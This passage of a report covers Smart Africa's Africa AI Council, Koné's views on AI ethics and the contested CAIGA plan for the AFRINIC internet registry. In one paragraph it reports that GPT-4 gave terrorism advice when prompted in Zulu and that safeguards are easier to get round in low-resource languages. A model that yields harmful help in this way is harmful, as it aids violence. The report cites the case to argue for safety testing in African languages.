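Koné regularly says that AI needs ethical rules. According to TechAfrica News, when he announced the Council, he compared AI to an "African arrow" that could bring prosperity if thrown with the right ethical frameworks and inclusive policies. In 2023 he called the European Union's data protection law a good reference point for Africa. Two years later he said that national AI strategies could differ but should share a basis of ethics, inclusion and sustainability.

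These are general principles, and in these interviews he does not name any use of AI he would ban or any test a developer should have to pass before selling a system to a government.

At the Internet Governance Forum, the moderator asked the speakers what would make AI strengthen democratic government instead of undermining it. Neema Iyer, who runs the Ugandan organisation Pollicy, spoke about misuse through automated disinformation and surveillance tools. Koné agreed in general terms with the other speakers and called the impact "worse than all of this", but then talked about bias, languages, computing power and where start-ups train their models. He warned that Africans could be left out of AI or have no control over it.

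No statement by Koné about AI-assisted weapons, dangerous capabilities in advanced models or loss of human control is readily available. He came closest in his foreword to the blueprint, where he asked for "safe and ethical adoption", and in his 2023 comments on cybersecurity, which were about protecting digital services in general. He may have discussed these risks elsewhere, since many of his speeches were never transcribed, but they are not among his usual themes.

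One reason may be his view, expressed at the forum, that Africa is looking for the most useful AI, not the most powerful. Someone who holds this view could easily regard the dangers of the most powerful models as a problem for the countries that build them. But by his own account, African start-ups already build on those models, so any weaknesses in them would affect African users too.

### The Brookings proposals

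Wiaterek and colleagues argue that the weaknesses may be even worse in Africa. They write that large language models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and that users can more easily get around the safeguards in languages with little training data. Their example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the example does not show how current systems behave, but it is a reason to test them in African languages. It also makes safety part of the language problem Koné already cares about.

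The first of the paper's two main proposals for the Council is a temporary working group of African experts on AI safety and security. The group would agree on a common African position, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings. According to the paper, the Council could convene the group immediately.

The second is a permanent regional task force. Its staff would check whether AI systems used in Africa meet safety standards, study how the risks differ there and help governments set up their own safety units. The authors argue that a shared body would be quicker and cheaper than dozens of national ones, since many governments would need a year or two to build the expertise.

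They argue in part that Africa was shut out of discussions at the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study advanced AI. This is overstated, because Kenya was a founding member in 2024. But Kenya's membership does not give other African governments a say. Kenya's minister now sits on the Council and could connect it with the network.

There is no sign that either body exists. None of the six working groups in iAfrica's report has safety or security in its title or description. Without creating a new structure, the Council could ask the governance group, which covers regulation, standards, policy and ethics, to take up the subject. A seventh working group would have cost very little. The missing task force is easier to excuse, since testing AI models takes money, computers and specialists who are in short supply everywhere.

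Wiaterek and colleagues also predicted that the Council would probably avoid "regulation-heavy positions", because Smart Africa emphasized innovation. Nothing since then has contradicted this prediction, but it has barely been tested, since the Council has no power to regulate and has not published a position on regulation. The 2021 blueprint's preference for soft rules supports the prediction, as does the choice of themes, most of which are about building an AI industry.

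### Company members and independence

The label "independent members" seems to mean only that these eight people are not ministers. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Orange, which all sell digital services in Africa, hold three of the 15 seats. Beguir and Marivate also have ties to AI companies, so five members have a commercial interest. Basinga's employer, the Gates Foundation, helped fund the work on the Council's strategy. No human rights or consumer organisation has a seat.

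Companies can offer money as well as expertise, and Koné expects private investors to provide much of the funding for AI in Africa. At the Internet Governance Forum, he pointed out that mobile operators already own data centres in Africa. The five members with commercial ties cannot outvote the other ten, and having the African Union Commission and the ITU involved in the selection gives some protection against favouritism.

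Still, these seats raise the same conflict of interest as the company seats on Smart Africa's Board. Google and Microsoft could lose business if the Council recommended that governments keep their data in Africa or buy from local suppliers, and they could profit if it recommended more spending on cloud services. Smart Africa also announced partnerships involving Google, Microsoft and Orange at the summit where it presented the Council, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025). The three companies are therefore both advisers to the alliance and partners in its projects.

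The Council has not published any recommendations, so it is not yet possible to check whether a company has influenced its advice. No reply from Smart Africa to concerns about independence is readily available. Its announcement cites a "rigorous selection process" and geographic balance, but does not say whether members must declare their interests or stay out of discussions that affect their employers. The 2021 blueprint had warned against dependence on "international platform monopolies" in African AI policy, so it would have been an obvious step to publish such rules with the list of names.

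## The dispute over Africa's internet address registry

In 2025, while setting up the Africa AI Council, Smart Africa tried to reform AFRINIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean region. Koné presented the reform as a way to give Africa a stronger voice in how the internet is run. His critics, many of them African, thought it would give governments power over a body that belongs to its members.

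### How AFRINIC works and why it stopped working

Every network on the internet needs unique numerical addresses. AFRINIC is one of five regional registries that hand out these addresses and record who holds them. It is a company in Mauritius, and its members are internet providers and other organisations that run networks. They elect the board and vote on the bylaws. Governments can join as members but have no special authority over the registry.

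AFRINIC must stay independent to keep its status as a recognised registry. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses worldwide, recognises registries under a policy called ICP-2. ICANN (2025) explained in a letter of 24 November that a registry must be an independent, non-profit association with open membership and the continuing support of its community.

The crisis began when AFRINIC tried to take back blocks of internet addresses it had given to a company called Cloud Innovation, which leased them to Chinese firms. The addresses were in the older IPv4 format and are valuable because they are scarce. Years of litigation in Mauritius followed. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, blames both sides. It calls Cloud Innovation's legal tactics "unethical and excessive", but argues that AFRINIC was just as destructive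 in trying to close down a business over where its customers used their addresses.

The litigation paralysed AFRINIC for about four years. Its accounts were frozen at one stage, and it could not do its main job of allocating addresses. A receiver eventually took charge of the election for a new board. The first vote, in June 2025, was annulled. Members voted again in September and elected a board that could run the registry.

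### The agreement with ICANN and the board elections

Smart Africa's project on internet governance began as a flagship meant to produce a blueprint like the alliance's others. Burkina Faso proposed it in 2021, according to ICANN's *African Engagement in the GAC* (2024), the transcript of a meeting in Kigali. Rodrigue Guiguemde, who presented the project for the Secretariat, later said that AFRINIC's troubles had prompted a Board resolution at Victoria Falls in 2023, and that the work that led to CAIGA followed from that resolution.

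In November 2024 Smart Africa signed a memorandum of understanding with ICANN. It covered training, public outreach and African participation in discussions of internet governance (TechAfrica News, *Today's Bulletin*, 2024), none of which required a plan for AFRINIC.

The alliance also took sides in AFRINIC's elections. Amin Dayekh, who owns an internet provider in West Africa and is an AFRINIC member, has been the most persistent critic of its role. A comment, evidently his, under the Internet Governance Project's article says Smart Africa held a closed meeting in April 2025 and presented a "toolkit" that listed 16 possible candidates and marked eight as preferred. In a letter to Dayekh, *Request for Clarification Regarding Reported April 2025 Smart Africa Meeting on AFRINIC* (2026), ICANN said that it had declined an invitation to observe a Smart Africa meeting in April 2025 because it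 wanted to stay neutral, and that it had endorsed no candidates.

All but one of Smart Africa's candidates won in September. Emmanuel Vitus, who defends the alliance, argues that its involvement saved the registry. Dayekh and Alice Munyua, a Kenyan specialist in internet governance, suspected an attempt to take control of the board. The Internet Governance Project rejects both accounts. It points out that an association of internet providers endorsed eight candidates, all of whom won, and that this list differed from Smart Africa's by one name. Guiguemde, a Smart Africa official whom the association had not endorsed, lost.

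The Internet Governance Project is probably right. Where the two lists agreed, nobody can tell which endorsement mattered, and in the one case where they differed, the members rejected Smart Africa's choice. Dayekh's complaint about the process is still fair. If his description of the toolkit is accurate, an alliance of governments privately chose its preferred candidates for the board of a body it does not belong to, two months before the first vote.

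### What CAIGA would have done

The blueprint, by the consulting firm Sense Strategy, has six areas of action. The first is reforming AFRINIC. The others are common African positions at international meetings, training, stronger networks, alignment with the African Union's long-term plans, and a new continental body, CAIGA.

Even the name was unsettled at ICANN's meeting in Dublin in October 2025. Koné called it the "Continental Africa Internet Governance Authority", and the consultant, Erik Almqvist, called it a council of "authorities". Guiguemde then announced that the "authorities" would now be called "agencies", because people had objected to the earlier word.

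Guiguemde described CAIGA as an organ of Smart Africa, like the Africa AI Council, that would not replace any existing body. Almqvist said it would coordinate but not set technical standards. According to his slides, it would be an "intergovernmental coordination mechanism" with a small secretariat, and would prepare African positions and organise the continent's representation abroad. None of these functions would give it power over AFRINIC.

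The critics' description is quite different. Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group's *Request for Clarification on ICANN's Engagement with Smart Africa*, a letter from the body that represents non-commercial users within ICANN, lists four disputed features:

- Smart Africa's heads of state could endorse changes as an alternative to ratification by AFRINIC's members.
- Participants would pay to take part.
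- There would be a second line of reporting, to Smart Africa's Secretariat.
- Governments could make recommendations directly to AFRINIC's board.

CAIGA's draft constitution and operating procedures should settle the matter, but they are not readily available. ICANN, which had less reason than the critics to exaggerate, also understood the proposal as allowing "direct governmental involvement" in running a registry, so CAIGA was probably meant to do more than coordinate. But the Internet Governance Project's phrase "supervisory powers" may be too strong, because a right to make recommendations is much weaker than a right to give orders. AFRINIC's board could have refused a recommendation, although refusing one backed by forty governments would have been awkward.

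Smart Africa was also preparing separate reforms of AFRINIC through an ad hoc committee. Its consultant, Claver Gatete, outlined them in the second part of the Dublin session. He preferred that Mauritius give AFRINIC the kind of legal immunity that international organisations have, so that nobody could sue it or freeze its money. If Mauritius refused, AFRINIC could move to a country that agreed. As a last resort, it could be dissolved and started again elsewhere. He also proposed regular internal audits, clearer limits on the board's role in daily management, and an end to proxy voting, which had let one person cast five other people's votes.

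Unlike CAIGA, immunity would deal directly with the cause of the paralysis. But it would also stop members with good grounds for complaint from suing AFRINIC, so they would need another independent way to challenge its decisions, and Gatete did not mention one. The changes to voting and auditing are more modest and do not depend on governments.

Accounts differ on when the heads of state would play their political role in this plan. Dayekh's CircleID article *When Neutrality Isn't Neutral* quotes the committee's report as saying that AFRINIC's members would vote on new bylaws first. Smart Africa's heads of state might then add their endorsement to show "continental political support". In Dublin, Guiguemde said that heads of state would discuss the reforms at the next Transform Africa Summit and decide how to put them to AFRINIC's new board. In that case, members would have been voting on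 proposals that heads of state had already discussed and perhaps approved.

### Koné's case in Dublin

Koné spoke online at the Dublin session on 26 October 2025, and his speech is in ICANN's *Smart Africa Internet governance Blueprint Presentation and CAIGA documents final review* (2025). He said more than 600 million Africans used the internet, but the institutions governing it were fragmented, short of resources and often poorly represented in global bodies such as ICANN. He called AFRINIC's crisis "a wake-up call" that had exposed these weaknesses and created an opportunity to fix them, and said Africa could no longer just consume rules designed elsewhere and had to become a "co-architect" of them. He makes much the same argument about control of data for AI.

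He presented the plan as a joint effort, saying that 15 member states, two regional economic communities and 14 international institutions had contributed over more than two years. The 15 states are a little over a third of Smart Africa's membership. He did not say how many of AFRINIC's own members had taken part.

Koné also promised an open review of the blueprint on Smart Africa's and ICANN's websites, after which it would go to the Steering Committee and then the Board. He called this approach "transparent and participatory". But he wanted the session to confirm the "final CAIGA framework" so that ministers could endorse it at the Transform Africa Summit, which was to open in Conakry, Guinea, on 12 November. That left 17 days, far too few for a serious public review of a new continental body.

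His general case is reasonable, because a registry that stops working harms networks across the continent and African governments have an interest in preventing that. But he did not explain how CAIGA would have prevented the lawsuits, or what it could do that AFRINIC's new board could not. A delegate later in the session came closer to an argument for CAIGA. He said that governments have an advisory committee at ICANN but nothing similar at AFRINIC, and he doubted that the crisis would have gone the same way if governments had been organised. That is a good argument for giving governments a channel to AFRINIC, but such a channel could be much simpler than CAIGA.

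The Internet Governance Project attributes a blunter view to Koné, quoting him as saying that the private sector and civil society had long driven internet governance in Africa, and "I applaud smart Africa" for bringing governments to the forefront. The head of Smart Africa is unlikely to have applauded it as an outsider would, and the remark is in neither transcript of the 26 October session. He may have said something like it elsewhere. ICANN (2025) lists him as an opening speaker at another African session the day before, for which no transcript is readily available. Without the original, the remark cannot safely be attributed to him.

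### The objections and Smart Africa's replies

Munyua's main objection was that the plan was unfair. CircleID's *Governance or Capture?* reports her view that nobody would accept such a plan for the registries in Europe, North America or Asia, and that Africa was being held to a lower standard. She also objected to outsiders drafting AFRINIC's bylaws and to political endorsement that could override its members. She did not oppose African digital sovereignty and accepted that governments should invest in infrastructure and coordinate policy, but she did not want them to control technical bodies directly.

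Dayekh focused on the lack of consultation. In his CircleID article, he says that Smart Africa emailed AFRINIC's members in August 2025 about an online meeting on the election and CAIGA, and exposed all their email addresses to one another. He says he received no further invitation. By that August, according to Guiguemde's own timeline, the alliance had been discussing CAIGA for nine months, mostly with ministers, regulators and people who attend ICANN's meetings.

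The Internet Governance Project goes further and rejects digital sovereignty as a basis for managing addresses. It argues that addresses are numbers that networks can use anywhere, so no state can have exclusive control over them as it does over territory. It predicts that CAIGA would bring years of new instability and is alarmed that some reformers want AFRINIC to expel Cloud Innovation and try again to recover the addresses. The group supports a market in which addresses move freely between regions, so it also has a position in the original dispute. Its warning about more litigation is persuasive even to someone who does not share that position. It is less reliable on the state of the plan, which it calls "little more than a set of powerpoint slides" although a draft constitution already existed. Christine Arida, an Egyptian delegate, thought that draft too heavy.

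In Dublin, Ibiso Kingsley-George of the Nigerian Communications Commission, a government regulator, asked on whose authority CAIGA would take charge of internet governance in Africa and whether the African Union supported it. She said that, as a regulator, she should have been happy with a plan that focused on governments, but that other groups needed a say too. Wisdom Donkor, who chairs a group of non-commercial users at ICANN, and Dawit Bekele of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, could not find civil society or technical experts in the proposed structure.

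Others were enthusiastic. Vincent Ngundi of Kenya's communications regulator called the blueprint "almost a dream come true", but asked who would pay for it and when each part would happen. Almqvist replied that the budget and timetable had yet to be worked out.

Guiguemde answered most of the objections for Smart Africa. He said CAIGA was for everyone with a stake in the internet, "not for government", and that "final review" meant the last series of consultations, not the last meeting. He promised another discussion in Accra in December. Above all, he was impatient with meetings that led to no action: "We need to start somewhere." His impatience was understandable after four years of failure at AFRINIC, but its members had elected a new board the month before, so the case for hurrying was weaker than in the spring. Robert Ford Nkusi, a former AFRINIC board member who welcomed CAIGA, similarly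 warned against duplicating the new board's work.

### ICANN's money and its denials

Smart Africa's speakers gave ICANN much of the credit. Koné thanked ICANN and GIZ for financial and logistical support, and Almqvist called the blueprint an initiative of Smart Africa, ICANN and GIZ. But two days after the session, a post on the African network operators' mailing list (AfNOG, 2025) reported that ICANN's John Crain had denied any "joint work" on CAIGA and said that ICANN had only explained ICP-2.

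In the letter of 24 November, ICANN's chief executive, Kurt Erik Lindqvist, wrote that ICANN had committed $40,000 to the blueprint as a general document on internet governance. He said ICANN had not asked for proposals on AFRINIC, had not assessed CAIGA in advance and did not endorse it. When Smart Africa asked for advice on CAIGA, ICANN referred it to public documents. Lindqvist added that it was "not clear" that the proposal met the ICP-2 principles, and that anyone who wanted governments to have a direct role in running registries should argue for it in the current revision of ICP-2.

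Both accounts can be true, since ICANN helped pay for a document that turned out to contain a proposal it had not requested. The letter is less convincing as a defence of ICANN's caution. ICANN (2025) had listed a session at its June meeting in Prague that would "present the foundation for the CAIGA coordination platform", with a member of its staff as facilitator. It therefore had at least five months to state its doubts publicly. Dayekh seems right to criticise ICANN for giving the project prestige while disclaiming responsibility for the result, even if nobody at ICANN intended this.

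### After the Conakry summit

There is no readily available announcement that the Transform Africa Summit endorsed CAIGA. Smart Africa publicised the Board's decisions that month to approve a digital health blueprint and establish the Africa AI Council, and it would probably have publicised an endorsement of CAIGA too. Ten days after the summit was due to close, ICANN still called the internet governance blueprint a draft and had heard that Smart Africa was considering a wider public consultation on it. Final approval in Conakry is therefore unlikely, though ministers may have expressed support there. Guiguemde said ministers had already backed the principle of CAIGA in online meetings that spring.

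The launch had been delayed before. In August 2025, AFRINIC's members received an invitation, sent from an email address in CAIGA's name, that mentioned an official launch at the Dublin meeting. In Dublin, Guiguemde said he hoped to have something working in 2026.

The latest dated evidence is a reply from May 2026 in which ICANN still referred to CAIGA as a proposal. Dayekh (2026), the sender of the email that ICANN was answering, had mentioned that a review of AFRINIC's bylaws was under way. It is not known whether CAIGA had been approved, changed or dropped by late 2026, and there is no sign that it had begun work.
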